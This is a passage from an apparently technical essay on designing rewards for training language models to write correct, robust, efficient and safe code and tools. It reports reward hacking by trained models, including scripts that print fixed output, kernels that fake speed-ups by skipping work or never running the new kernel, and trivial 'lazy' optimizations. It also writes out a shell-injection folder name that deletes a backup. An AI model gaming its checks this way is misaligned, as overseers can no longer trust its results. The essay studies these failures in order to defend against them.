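The effect of false negatives depends on how many correct scripts the tests reject. If they reject all of them, every attempt may get a reward of 0, in which case the policy learns nothing and the computing time is wasted. If they reject only some, the policy learns whatever distinguishes the accepted scripts, such as returning text instead of printing it.

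When tests check a requirement that can't be guessed from the task description, a model that has seen the answer before has an advantage. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that its reviewers considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests needed an `edit_only` parameter that the description did not explicitly require. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. Rewarding such a solution in training would reinforce recall as much as programming skill.

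### All or nothing, or partial credit

Even with good tests, the designer has to turn the results into a reward. A pass/fail reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. It is harder to exploit than partial credit, but it wastes every group in which all attempts fail, and such groups are common. In the first 127 updates of one run by Liu and colleagues, 35.0% of rollouts were in groups where all eight attempts failed, and 16.6% were in groups where all eight succeeded.

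Partial credit gives failed attempts different scores. *RefineRL* (2026) compares two versions. If a script passes k of n tests before its first failure, the rewards are

R_linear = k/n

R_squared = (k/n)²

Suppose the log tool has ten tests, and only the last two contain an old log. A script that does nothing passes the first eight and earns 0.8, or 0.64 with the squared formula. If the other three attempts in its group crash and earn 0, its advantage is +1.73 with either formula. A fully correct script in its place would have the same advantage, so training would reinforce the useless script just as strongly.

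Squaring the reward helps only if the group also contains a better script. In a group with one correct script, one that does nothing and two that crash, the advantage of the script that does nothing is +0.77 with the linear reward, +0.54 with the squared reward and −0.58 with pass/fail. A simpler remedy in this case is to put a test with an old log first, because the count stops at the first failure and the script that does nothing then gets a reward of 0.

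*Beyond Binary* (2026) addresses the same weakness by giving each test its own weight in the sum, since a plain fraction treats all tests alike even though some are much harder than others. If the two tests with old logs carried most of the weight, doing nothing would earn very little.

Credit for the lowest checks is even easier to earn. In *SecureCodeRL* (2026), a program earns 0.2 if it parses, 0.4 if it also runs without error and 0.6 if it prints anything. Only the remaining 0.4 depends on the tests, so a program that prints "hello" gets more than half the maximum reward.

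*Agnostics* (2025) reports training models on such a reward, in which Lua programs earned 0.2 if they finished without an error but gave a wrong answer. The models began to write programs that ignored the problem and printed fixed text such as "0". The models also solved fewer problems than the comparison model on two benchmarks.

Rewarding the fraction of tests passed did less harm when *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) compared it directly with pass/fail, but it brought little lasting benefit. Models given partial credit learned faster at first. By the end of training, they were slightly more likely than models trained on pass/fail to solve a problem in one attempt, but less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts. Partial credit is therefore most useful early on, when the policy fails nearly every task. Before using it, a developer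 can check how much reward a script that does nothing would receive.

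## Robustness: whether the tool works on harder inputs and for other users

Script A passes every test of the log tool so far, but it could still cause trouble for the next person who uses it. Robustness is how well a tool works outside the conditions its author had in mind. A robust tool handles inputs that are larger than expected, malformed or unusual, and it reports when it can't do its job. A caller can also use it correctly after seeing only its schema.

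*A Preliminary Study on the Robustness of Code Generation* (2025) uses a narrower definition that covers boundary conditions, invalid inputs and unexpected events at run time. It lists missing null checks as a recurring fault in model-written code, meaning that the code never checks whether a value is absent. Script A has several faults of this general kind:

| Situation | What script A does |
|---|---|
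| The caller mistypes the folder name | Creates an empty archive, moves nothing and reports no error |
| The archive already holds a file with the same name as an old log | May move some files before it stops with an error |
| Another program deletes a log while the script is running | Can stop with an error halfway through |
| The archive is on another disk, and the computer crashes while copying a file | Leaves a partial copy, and the next run stops with an error at that file |

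The mistyped name is the worst case, because the caller has no reason to suspect that anything went wrong. Two extra lines at the start of the function would fix it:

```python
    if not Path(folder).is_dir():
        raise NotADirectoryError(folder)
```

Ordinary tests give no reward for these lines, since every test uses a folder that exists.

### Fuzzing

A fuzzer runs a program on many random or deliberately awkward inputs and looks for crashes, hangs and wrong results. For the log tool, it might try an empty folder name, a path to a file instead of a folder, or a folder with 100,000 entries. A folder name with a semicolon would reveal the flaw in script D.

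Random text rarely gets far into a program, so fuzzers often start from realistic inputs. In EvalPlus, a technique described in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025), a language model writes sample inputs, and a program then changes their values or shuffles their lists while keeping the data types the same. However, a model's code may look better on inputs from the same model than on inputs from another.

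The verifier also needs the correct output for each input. In translation from C to Rust, the original program can serve as the reference. *AdaTrans* (2026) generates typical and extreme inputs and treats the C program's outputs as correct. The system in *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* (2025) runs both versions until it finds a difference or reaches a time limit, which it counts as success. Used as a reward, that rule could favour slow code, because a slow program gets through fewer inputs before time runs out. Testing on a fixed number of inputs would avoid this.

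A newly written tool usually has no such reference, so the verifier needs a general rule, as in property-based testing. For the log tool, the verifier could accept a run if the right files moved, or if the tool raised an error and left both folders unchanged. But a script that rejects every input would satisfy this rule, so the verifier also has to distinguish valid inputs from invalid ones and treat an error on a valid input as a failure.

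Researchers have combined fuzzing with reinforcement learning mainly to train the fuzzer. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) covers two examples. RLF earns reward for finding vulnerabilities and reaching more of the program's code. CovRL-Fuzz earns more for reaching rarely visited code and loses reward for invalid inputs.

In the closest work on training models to write code, another model writes the tests. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes UTRL, which rewards one model for writing tests that expose faults and another for writing code that passes them. In *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a 4-billion-parameter model wrote the unit tests used to reward a 14-billion-parameter coder, which improved about as much as it did with ground-truth labels. Such tests can include hostile inputs, but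 neither method requires them to.

There is little direct evidence on what happens when training rewards an agent for writing tools that withstand hostile inputs. Even in C-to-Rust translation, where the original program could supply the correct output for any random input, training can rely on ordinary tests. *Towards Reliable C-to-Rust Translation with Rule-Guided Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets the reward to the share of test cases the translated program passes, or −1 if it passes none.

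### Fault injection

Fault injection breaks something the tool depends on while leaving the input unchanged. The tester might fill the disk, change the format of a reply or make a web service time out. According to *ReliabilityBench* (2026), chaos engineering, the practice of deliberately causing failures in live systems, grew out of Netflix's Simian Army.

In *Safe by Accident*, Mahmud, Rahman and Shahriyar (2026) applied fault injection to code written by language models. They collected 9,100 solutions from ten models to 24 everyday backend tasks, such as transferring money or refunding an order. Their test program crashed each working solution just before it changed a database or file or sent an email, then ran it again as an operator would. When the request didn't mention crashes, 39% of the working solutions left data half-updated after at least one crash, for example with money taken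 from one account but not added to the other.

Much of the remaining safety came from a default setting in Python's database library, which groups changes into a transaction so that a crash before the end undoes all of them. In autocommit mode, which is also common, the library saves each change immediately. Of the database code that survived every crash in the default mode, 54% left half-updated data in autocommit mode. This code would have earned full reward if tested only in the default mode. Running the tests in both modes would catch these failures but require roughly twice as many runs.

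Mahmud and colleagues tested the code but did not train on the results. Their test program does give repeatable results, which a reward needs. When they reran all 202,401 crash scenarios, every outcome matched the first run. This required them to control the clock, the temporary folders and the order in which Python handles some data. Each solution has about 22 scenarios on average, so a training run with many attempts per prompt would require a large number of tests. They also found that asking for crash safety in the prompt helped every model, so a developer could try that before building a new reward.

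Some training methods use injected faults, but they train the agent that calls the tool, not the one that writes it. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) made tool calls fail at random during reinforcement learning. A 3-billion-parameter model coped with low failure rates, but at 10% it learned more slowly and performed worse. *PALADIN* (2025) inserted timeouts, malformed outputs and other errors into recorded attempts, and GPT-5 wrote recoveries for the model to learn from. RobustBench-TC used GRPO with several kinds of disturbance but, according to *Bench2Robust* (2026), left failed tool responses out of training.

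A tool's error messages matter because the agents that call it handle failures badly. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) cites a benchmark in which agents face timeouts, missing tools, changed schemas and silently corrupted results. In up to 22.2% of trials, agents called the same tool three or more times in a row. To reward clear error messages, a verifier could disable one of the tool's dependencies and give credit only if the tool reports the failure.

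### How SMITH rewards usable tools

Tam and colleagues' method, SMITH, rewards usability more directly. It trains one policy on equal numbers of build tasks and use tasks. In a build task, the policy receives four questions with their answers and writes a Python function and a schema for solving similar questions. In a use task, it receives a question and some schemas, but not the code, and has to answer by calling a tool. SMITH trains the policy with DAPO, a variant of GRPO.

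A build task earns an evaluation reward equal to the share of 16 hidden questions that the evaluator model answers through a successful tool call. The format reward adds 0.5 if the response contains exactly one block of code and one schema, with matching function names and parameters. If the evaluator answers 12 of the 16 questions using a well-formed tool, the total reward is 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25. A response with no usable code or schema earns nothing.

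An LLM judge also gives the tool an overall score from 0 to 1. The score is halved if the code and schema don't match, and a tool with a syntax error scores −0.5. SMITH keeps this score separate from the evaluation and format rewards when it updates the policy. An earlier configuration with different scoring rules collapsed during training. Tam and colleagues describe the judge in one place as a regularly updated copy of the policy, and in another as an external model with 30 billion parameters.

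The judge is instructed to look for visible warning signs, such as hard-coded limits, unfinished branches and errors that the code catches and ignores, rather than trace the code's execution. In one example from the instructions, a tidy, well-documented function that solves quadratic equations gets only 1 out of 5 for correctness because the task includes an equation of degree five. The judge is the only part of SMITH's reward that examines error handling directly.

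Any tool that answers at least one hidden question correctly enters a shared pool, which holds up to 20 tools for each type of puzzle. Once the pool has 20 tools for a type, each new one replaces the lowest-scoring one. In a use task, the policy receives the newest tool for the right type of puzzle and two tools for other types, so it has to choose by reading the schemas. A correct answer earns a reward of 1.76 after one turn, 1.52 after two, and never less than 0.6. This reward trains the caller and isn't added to the reward for the attempt that wrote the tool.

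The entry requirement is low, since a tool can fail 15 of its 16 questions and still join the pool. It is also unclear how much the schemas matter. According to an appendix to the paper, every function had to be named `solve` and take a single parameter, `question`. A caller could then paste in the question, which would make the schema much less important. But functions elsewhere in the paper have different names and parameters, so the rule may not have applied throughout.

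### Easy examples and hard questions

SMITH's hidden questions are harder than the examples that the tool's author sees. Tam and colleagues trained it on 13 types of puzzle from a collection called Reasoning-Gym, which can generate new puzzles at a chosen difficulty. Three of the types show the difference:

| Puzzle | Examples shown to the author | Hidden questions |
|---|---|---|
| Counting ones in a binary number | Numbers up to 1 million | Numbers from 10 million to 100 million |
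| Polynomial equations | Degree 1 or 2 | Degree 3 to 5 |
| Tower of Hanoi | 3 disks, 7 moves | 5 disks, 31 moves |

Scoring tools on hidden questions penalises shortcuts like script B's. A tool that just looks up the answers to the four examples scores 0, so it has a negative advantage whenever its group also contains a general tool. A function that solves only quadratic equations would fail in the same way.

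The method catches a shortcut only if the shortcut fails on harder puzzles. For instance, `count_one_bits` gives wrong results for negative numbers, but that puzzle's examples and hidden questions contain only positive ones. A version that handled negative numbers correctly would earn no extra evaluation reward. The puzzle generators also produce only well-formed questions, so they don't test how a tool responds to malformed input.

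Tam and colleagues also tested larger inputs outside the training puzzles. They started with TabMWP, a benchmark of questions about small tables, most with fewer than ten rows, and made a harder version with up to 5,000 rows, extra columns and misleading rows with similar names. The model wrote its tool from four of the original tables and then used it on the large ones. SMITH's 4-billion-parameter model scored 40.4%. The same model without this training scored 19.7% with LATM's prompting method and 36.4% with TroVE's, so training gave only a modest advantage over the best prompting system.

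### Which parts of SMITH mattered

Tam and colleagues also trained versions with parts of the method changed or removed. The table shows their percentage accuracy on the training puzzle types, ten new types, the large tables, and GQA, a benchmark of questions about images. For GQA, the tools combine three ready-made vision functions.

| Version | Training types | New types | Large tables | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
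| Untrained model | 61.85 | 47.01 | 19.70 | 20.86 |
| Tool writing only, 30-billion evaluator | 77.43 | 59.39 | 15.60 | 37.01 |
| Tool writing only, 4-billion evaluator | 73.88 | 68.80 | 17.70 | 35.82 |
| Separate writer and caller | 76.44 | 58.93 | 13.90 | 35.04 |
| SMITH, evaluator never updated | 80.29 | 66.89 | 25.81 | 24.58 |
| SMITH without the judge | 82.57 | 67.81 | 18.30 | 42.63 |
| SMITH with one hidden question | 78.64 | 73.93 | 46.77 | 32.30 |
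| Full SMITH | 86.61 | 78.33 | 40.40 | 42.62 |

On new puzzle types, removing the judge lowered the score by 10.5 points, and never updating the evaluator lowered it by 11.4. Using 16 hidden questions instead of one raised the score on those puzzles by 4.4 points but lowered accuracy on the large tables by 6.4.

Tam and colleagues conclude that the gain comes from training one model to both write and call tools. They point out that the separate writer and caller scored only 58.93% on new types, while one version trained only to write tools scored 68.80%. But the separate pair used the writer trained with the 30-billion-parameter evaluator. That writer had already scored 59.39% without a specialist caller, so adding the caller made almost no difference. Models trained jointly without the judge, or without evaluator updates, also scored slightly below 68.80%. The results support the full combination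 more clearly than they support joint training alone.

The paper gives three figures for the full method on new puzzle types: 79.8% in the abstract, 79.9% in the main results and 78.33% in this comparison. These differences are minor, since repeated evaluations in the main results varied by about 2.2 points. Gaps of one or two points between versions are hard to interpret for the same reason.

### Whether other models can use the tools

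Tam and colleagues tested the robustness of SMITH's tools by giving them to a model that hadn't written them, the 350-million-parameter LFM2.5-350M. On new puzzle types, it scored 11.6% without tools, 23.4% with tools from the untrained 4-billion-parameter model, and 42.9% with SMITH's tools. It scored about the same (41.5%) with tools from an untrained 30-billion-parameter model as it did with SMITH's.

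The researchers also tried using the small model's results as the reward for tool writing. With the resulting tools, the small model scored only 30.2% on new puzzle types. Better tools didn't help the small model on the large tables or the image questions, where it scored about 4% and 0.1% no matter which model wrote the tools. For the training puzzle types, the paper reports the small model's score with SMITH's tools as 38.9% in a table but 21.1% in the text.

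A larger model, with 30 billion parameters, also did better with SMITH's tools than with its own, scoring 76.6% overall compared with 70.2%. The difference was small on new puzzle types (74.5% against 71.9%) but much greater on the large tables (38.8% against 0.7%). Since the larger model wasn't trained to write tools, these results don't show that small models write better tools in general.

A caller can also make up for an unclear schema by trying the tool first. *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains models to make trial calls before relying on an unfamiliar tool. The reward is one point for correct format and one for a correct answer. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model averaged 66.4% on StableToolBench, a tool-use benchmark, compared with 58.4% for the next best method on the same base model. A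 caller like this might be a poor evaluator in SMITH, because its trial calls could compensate for the unclear schemas that the reward is meant to penalise. Trial calls can also do damage if the tool moves or deletes files.

SMITH's results come mostly from puzzles with exact answers, and the trained models have at most 8 billion parameters. Each tool is a single Python function with a schema, whereas real tools often consist of several files or depend on a server. Tam and colleagues ran the code in a sandbox but did not certify that malicious prompts can't produce unsafe tools. They also didn't ask people to judge whether the schemas were readable. The method needs fairly little compute to try, since each training run took 36 to 72 hours on one workstation graphics card.

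### Rewarding help with a later task

SAGE, the method of Wang and colleagues, tests whether a tool is useful on a second, similar task instead of a set of test questions. With the extra points described earlier, an attempt that solves both tasks and reuses a function earns 2 on each, while one that solves both without reuse earns 1 on each. If a group is evenly split, the advantages are +0.5 with reuse and −0.5 without, so training favours reuse even though every attempt solved both tasks.

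The bonus doesn't depend on how much the function helped. One function in the paper looks up a password and logs in to Spotify. Calling it again in the second task saves a few lines of code but can earn the same bonus as calling a function that does most of the task.

Even so, the model trained with the bonus completed all three tasks in 60.7% of AppWorld scenarios, compared with 55.4% when training rewarded only task success. With an empty library at test time, its score fell to 54.8% and its average number of steps per task rose from 12.1 to 16.0. Its success rate on individual tasks hardly changed (71.4% against 72.0%), so the library mainly helped the agent complete all the related tasks in a scenario.

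Training on three tasks in a row instead of two reduced the score to 54.8%. Wang and colleagues suggest that most useful functions come from the first task, so the agent earns rewards on later tasks mainly for reuse. The functions available to different attempts also diverge as the sequence gets longer, which makes comparisons within a group noisier.

How the agent searches for functions also affects its score. Without labels showing which tasks belonged together, it scored 60.1% when it looked for earlier requests with similar wording and 56.0% when it searched the functions themselves. Matching by wording probably benefits from AppWorld's design, because tasks in the same scenario have nearly identical instructions.

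SAGE tests each function less thoroughly than SMITH does. A function that works half the time has a 50% chance of looking perfect on a single later task. SMITH's average over 16 questions is much steadier, with a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 16) = 0.125

if the questions are independent. SAGE's second task also involves a different simulated user but is not deliberately harder, so it gives weaker evidence about difficult inputs. Its advantage is realism, because AppWorld's tasks involve actions such as sending messages and transferring money between simulated users. However, Wang and colleagues tested SAGE only on AppWorld.

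## Efficiency: rewarding scripts that are fast and cheap to run

A tool can be correct and robust but still too slow to use. Suppose script E, which rescans the whole folder for every file, takes a microsecond to read one folder entry. With 10 files, it spends a tenth of a millisecond reading, which nobody would notice. With 10,000 files, it spends 100 seconds, compared with a hundredth of a second for script A.

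Running time is only one of the costs that a reward could cover:

| Cost | How a log tool could waste it |
|---|---|
| Running time | Rescanning the folder for every file |
| Memory | Loading each log completely in order to copy it |
| API calls | Sending one request per file to an online archive that accepts batches |
| Money | Paying a service to work out dates that the file system already stores |
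| The caller's tokens | Returning 10,000 file names when the caller needs only a count |

Reducing the use of some resources can increase the use of others. For example, a tool that stores earlier results can answer faster but needs more memory. Some resources are also easier to measure than others. A verifier can count API calls and tokens exactly, while running time varies between runs. Even so, the most detailed training studies reward only running time, so there is much less evidence about the other resources.

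### Why simply adding running time fails

Training a model to write correct code does little to make that code fast. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained models to solve competitive-programming problems in Python and ranked each correct program by speed against human solutions to the same problem. A 7-billion-parameter model trained only to pass tests gave a correct answer in 43.5% of attempts, but only 18.0% were both correct and as fast as the fastest half of the human solutions.

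A reward for faster programs is noisy because other processes compete for the same machine, so identical code can take different amounts of time to run. Chambon and colleagues cite earlier work that measured a spurious 1.91-fold speed-up between identical programs. When they timed unchanged code on machines that were also running training, its rank among human solutions moved by 41.2 percentile points on average.

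GRPO magnifies this noise if it divides by the spread of the group's rewards. Two of four identical copies of script A could then count as failures because they happened to take 0.10 seconds instead of 0.08.

Many tests are also too small to separate a fast program from a slow one. The original tests in Chambon and colleagues' data took 0.088 seconds on average, so timing noise of a few hundredths of a second could change which program ranks as faster. Testing on a folder of 10 files has the same problem, because A and E differ by less than a tenth of a millisecond.

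Finally, wrong programs are often fast. A program that prints "0" and stops will run faster than any real solution. When Chambon and colleagues rewarded only speed, the model stopped producing correct programs altogether.

They also tried a more sensible version, which rewarded only correct programs and gave a higher reward to those with a lower average running time. On the original tests, at best 18.9% of attempts were in the fastest half. On larger tests, the share reached 21.7%, but a model rewarded for correctness alone on the same tests reached 20.6% and was correct more often (46.9% against 43.1%).

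### Larger tests and isolated timing

To get usable times, Chambon and colleagues first built larger tests. For each problem, a language model wrote ten programs that generate inputs, and each program supplied 15 candidate tests. The researchers kept a test only if the human solutions agreed on its output. They then kept only problems for which the running times of correct human solutions varied enough to give a meaningful ranking. At most 3.8% of problems met this standard with the original tests, while 48.2% did with the new ones. After all filtering, 1,302 of 12,275 problems remained.

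They also moved the timing to a separate cluster that isolates each run. They could not correct the noisy local times afterwards, because a formula fitted to 36,660 pairs of measurements predicted new ones less accurately than guessing the average. On the isolated cluster, a program's rank varied by about 3 percentile points between repeated measurements. Strong and weak programs were 47 points apart on average, so the remaining noise rarely hid a large difference.

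Even the separate cluster's speed varied with its load. Chambon and colleagues therefore discarded groups of attempts more than 30 training steps old, so that training would not mix times from different conditions. They also skipped the division by the group's standard deviation to avoid magnifying the noise.

### Before, during or after the run

Chambon and colleagues distinguish three points at which the verifier can apply a time constraint. Before the run, it can choose which large tests to use. During the run, it can stop a program that exceeds a time limit. After the run, it can compare the recorded times with those of human solutions. The table shows the percentage of attempts by the 7-billion-parameter model that met each standard after 10,000 training steps, with the strongest or nearly strongest version of each approach.

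| Reward | Correct | Correct and in fastest half | Correct and in fastest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only, original tests | 43.5 | 18.0 | 7.7 |
| Correctness only, with larger tests | 46.9 | 20.6 | 9.3 |
| Average running time, original tests | 44.9 | 18.9 | 8.3 |
| Average running time, larger tests | 43.1 | 21.7 | 10.9 |
| Before: only tests that humans' programs finish in under 2 seconds on average | 46.9 | 29.2 | 17.4 |
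| During: limit of 0.5 seconds per test | 47.3 | 29.4 | 17.5 |
| After: must rank in the fastest 30% | 46.2 | 31.3 | 19.1 |

The gain from 18.0% to 31.3% is far larger than the noise between training runs, but the differences among the last three rows are not. Two single runs can differ by about two points in the fastest-half column by chance. The results are therefore clearer evidence for using a well-built time constraint than for putting it in any particular place.

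The same ranking reward raised the fastest-half score of CWM, a 32-billion-parameter coding model from Meta, from 30.7% to 50.4%. Better tests explain part of both improvements. With the larger tests and a reward for correctness alone, CWM made about a quarter of its total gain, reaching 35.6%.

The settings mattered a lot within each approach. Keeping only tests that take under 0.1 seconds gave a fastest-half score of 20.2%, because it removed the tests that separate fast programs from slow ones. A 2-second time limit gave 22.1%, while a half-second limit gave 29.4%. Limits set separately for each test from human running times were too harsh. After 5,000 steps, models trained with these limits were correct in only 31.0% to 35.5% of attempts, compared with 40.9% and 42.9% for two other timing rewards.

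Ranking needs a collection of human solutions, which a newly requested log tool won't have. A fixed time limit needs only a number and a large enough test. On a folder of 10,000 files, a ten-second limit would stop script E and leave A plenty of time to move the files, so the result would usually be right even on a noisy machine. Smaller differences in speed would still need careful timing. E is adequate for a folder of ten files, so someone also has to decide how many files the tool should handle.

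### Which forms of reward worked

With the ranking method, Chambon and colleagues compared several ways of turning correctness and speed into one number. These are percentages for the smaller model:

| Form of reward | Correct | Correct and in fastest half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if correct and fast enough, −1 otherwise | 46.2 | 31.3 |
| Separate levels for wrong, correct but slow, and correct and fast | 47.6 | 29.8 |
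| −1 if wrong, otherwise a score from 0 to 1 that rises with rank | 47.6 | 24.3 |
| Points for correctness and for speed, added together | 35.8 | 25.4 |
| Speed only | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Adding the points did badly because a fast but wrong program could still earn some of them. This mattered much less for CWM, where the sum gave 68.3% correct and 49.9% in the fastest half, compared with 70.2% and 50.4% for the best form.

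The smooth score did worse than a simple threshold even though it contains more information. Chambon and colleagues suggest that coarse levels filter out some of the timing noise. A threshold also has an advantage for stored tools, because a time limit with some slack allows time for precautions. Script A, for example, takes a little time to check that the folder exists, and a smooth score would penalise it slightly for the check.

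Under the all-or-nothing form, a correct but slow program earns no more than a wrong one. If no attempt in a group is fast enough, the policy learns nothing from the correct ones. At the start of training, 40% to 50% of groups could give no signal, either for this reason or because all attempts succeeded. But a speed requirement can also make easy problems useful again, because attempts that are all correct may still differ in speed. CWM skipped about 10% fewer batches with the speed requirement than without it.

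Correctness also fell somewhat on LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems. CWM's score dropped from 56.4% to 53.9%, mainly because its score on the hard problems dropped from 29.8% to 25.8%. This test used small inputs and no time limits, so faster code did not score higher. When both models solved a problem, the typical solution from the model trained for speed was faster in 82.9% of comparisons.

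The models mostly learned small optimizations. Chambon and colleagues took the fastest of 20 attempts from each version of CWM and had a language model classify the differences. In 47% of the pairs it could classify, the model trained for speed won by reading input or writing output more efficiently, and in 34% it won through minor changes such as tighter loops. It won by scaling better on large inputs, as script E needs to, in only 13% of the pairs. These shares are rough because the classifier identified the faster program only 68% of the time.

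As a side effect, the trained models tended to remove class wrappers and other structure that slowed the program but that a test system required. This would matter a lot for self-written tools, because a stored tool is useless if its code drops the function name or parameters specified in its schema. SMITH's format reward, which requires the code and schema to match, would guard against this.

### Limiting the reward for speed

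When a reference program exists, the verifier can reward the speed-up, which is the reference's running time divided by the new program's. Researchers have used this reward most for GPU kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics processors. Kernels usually replace code written in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, so a correct reference is available.

An unlimited reward for speed-up is risky, because one faulty measurement can outweigh everything else in a group. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AMDKernelVault*, used a bounded reward to train an 8-billion-parameter model. A kernel earns 0.4 if it compiles and another 1.0 if its output is correct. For a speed-up s of at least 1, it can also earn

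r_perf = min(0.375 · (log₂ s)², 1.5)

The logarithm is the number of doublings in speed. A kernel that is twice as fast as the reference earns 0.375, and one that is four times as fast earns the maximum of 1.5. A kernel wrongly measured as 15 times as fast still earns only 1.5. Squaring the logarithm keeps the reward for small speed-ups low, so a kernel that seems 10% faster earns 0.007.

In one of the paper's examples, the model's first kernel compiled but gave invalid numbers, and it earned 0.4. After reading the error, the model wrote a correct version that was 2.17 times as fast as the reference, which earned a total of 1.87, including 0.47 for speed. In two other examples, kernels that were 5.18 and 9.13 times as fast as the reference both earned the maximum of 2.9, so the model had no incentive to produce the larger speedup.

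Two other groups limit the reward in different ways. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DR. KERNEL*, give a correct kernel

R = 1 + min(s, 3)

and an incorrect one 0. Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, use a curve that flattens gradually:

R = 1 / (1 + e^−(1 + s − 1.8))

Again, only correct kernels qualify for the speed bonus. The table shows what share of the available bonus each formula gives, with zero set at a correct kernel that runs as fast as the reference.

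| Speed-up | Squared logarithm, cap at 4× | Straight line, cap at 3× | Flattening curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1× | 0.5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2× | 25% | 50% | 49% |
| 3× | 63% | 100% | 78% |
| 4× | 100% | 100% | 91% |

The squared logarithm is least affected by small timing errors, but it also gives little reward to a model whose first real improvements are small. Nobody has compared these three formulas under the same conditions. *AMDKernelVault* supports its cap only with a qualitative remark that training was not very sensitive to it and that it helped against noisy readings late in training. Liu and colleagues rated both partial credit for compiling and omitting division by the standard deviation as much more important.

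### False and trivial speed-ups

A measured speed-up can also be false because the program didn't do the work the designer wanted to speed up. In the kernel studies, some submissions used the existing library for the calculation and never ran the new kernel they included. In others, the new kernel ran but didn't affect the result. The studies also found that a submission could skip part of the calculation while the verifier was timing it.

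Such tricks can receive a high reward. The formula in *DR. KERNEL* would give a copy of the reference 2 out of a possible 4, because the copy would be correct and have a speed-up of about 1. Liu and colleagues therefore record which kernels run and treat a submission as incorrect if none do. Training without this check stopped improving after about 50 steps. When they trained their 14-billion-parameter model with the check, the share of submissions that failed it fell from about 20% to about 3% over the course of training.

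That drop covers only the behaviour the check detects. A kernel that runs but contributes nothing would pass, and so would one that replaces only a trivial step, which Liu and colleagues describe as lazy optimization. In one such case, the new kernel accounted for 0.014% of the processing time, so it could hardly have made the program faster. In a better solution, the new kernels accounted for 86.15%.

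Liu and colleagues added this share, a number between 0 and 1, to the reward of correct kernels. The extra term may help a model attempt the difficult parts, but it can also favour slower code, despite their argument that the speed-up will still dominate because the share can't exceed 1. For example, a kernel that does nearly all the work at half the reference's speed earns 1 + 0.5 + 1 = 2.5, while one that does almost none of it but matches the reference's speed earns about 2.

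They also filtered the training data, dropping attempts in which the new kernels took less than 30% of the processing time and keeping all those above 40% and a random selection in between. Together, the two measures clearly raised the share of kernels that were correct and at least 1.2 times as fast as the reference, which making training more stable had not done. On the middle level of KernelBench, a standard set of kernel problems, the 8-billion-parameter model's share rose from 5.6% before reinforcement learning to 20.0% after it.

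The size of a speed-up also depends on the reference it is measured against. On the same problems, the 14-billion-parameter model reached a 1.2-fold speed-up in 25.6% of attempts against ordinary PyTorch code, but in only 1.9% against code that PyTorch's own compiler had already optimised. Most of the apparent improvement was therefore no better than what a standard tool already provides.

Tehrani and colleagues at the company Makora used the compiled version as the reference from the start. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-5 and added two checks to protect the reward. A program first traces the code from its entry point to check that it refers to a new kernel. GPT-5 then checks the submission for known and new tricks. Tracing alone is weaker than recording what runs, because code can refer to a kernel that it never runs. The paper doesn't report the rate of false speed-ups before and after the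 checks were added, so it is unclear how well they worked.

The training improved correctness much more than speed. In one attempt, GPT-5 wrote a correct kernel for 77.0% of problems, up from 43.7%, and beat the compiler on 21.8%, up from 14.8%. Its correct kernels ran at 0.81 times the compiler's speed on average, up from 0.73. Tehrani and colleagues point out that the later average includes harder problems and that their reward gave speed little weight. A correct kernel that matches the compiler's speed receives a reward of 0.55 out of 1, and one that runs at half that speed still receives 0.43.

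## Safety: flaws in the code and harm when it runs

Scripts C and D are both fast, and both are dangerous, but for different reasons. Script C does harm every time it runs, because it deletes the logs it should move. Script D does its job until somebody attacks it. It could look like this:

```python
import os

def archive_old_logs(folder, archive):
    os.makedirs(archive, exist_ok=True)
    os.system(f"find {folder} -maxdepth 1 -name '*.log' "
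              f"-mmin +43200 -exec mv {{}} {archive} ';'")
```

Suppose the folder name is `/srv/logs; rm -r /srv/backup #`. The shell lists the files in `/srv/logs`, deletes the backup folder and ignores the rest of the line as a comment. An agent could pass the tool such a name after copying it from an email or a web page. The usual fix is to start `find` without a shell and pass the folder name as a separate argument.

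Ordinary tests miss D because they use ordinary folder names, and D gives the right result for those. These tests also miss harm outside the results they check, such as a hidden upload of the logs to another computer.

The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) cites a study of 1,030 agent runs in which 170 patches passed the available tests despite leaving out protections, fixing the problem inadequately or adding new vulnerabilities. Language models reviewing the patches did not reliably catch these flaws either.

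### Looking for weaknesses with a static analyser

Bandit is a static analyser for Python, which means it examines code without running it. It looks for risky constructs such as weak cryptography, unsafe ways of starting other programs, and `eval`, which executes text as code. It should flag script D. But it matches patterns without checking whether an attacker could exploit the code, so it would probably also flag a version of D that quotes the folder name safely.

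*SecureCodeRL* converts Bandit's findings into a security score between 0 and 1 and adds it, with a weight, to the score for working code. In the pilot evaluation, four models each wrote programs for 20 prompts. Bandit flagged none of the programs, so every model scored 1.0 for security.

A score that never varies cannot teach anything. In GRPO, adding the same constant c to every reward in a group leaves the differences unchanged:

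(r_i + c) − (mean + c) = r_i − mean

*SecureCodeRL* uses PPO, a related method that compares rewards with a learned estimate instead of a group average, but PPO can't learn from a constant part of the reward either. The paper doesn't report how often Bandit flagged programs during training.

The choice of tasks explains much of this result. A program that solves a competitive-programming problem reads text and prints an answer, so it rarely needs to open a shell or handle a password. In an earlier benchmark on the same kind of problem, three larger models already wrote clean programs 96.3% to 99.7% of the time.

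A program can also pass a security check because it contains nothing to analyse. In the pilot, one of the trained models wrote valid Python for only 15% of the prompts, yet all its programs counted as secure. A cruder tool that counts risky patterns found more of them in the best-performing model's programs, which *SecureCodeRL* attributes to longer and more varied code. Before training, a developer could check that the security score differs between attempts at the same task, and choose tasks for which the model is likely to write insecure solutions.

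### A trained detector

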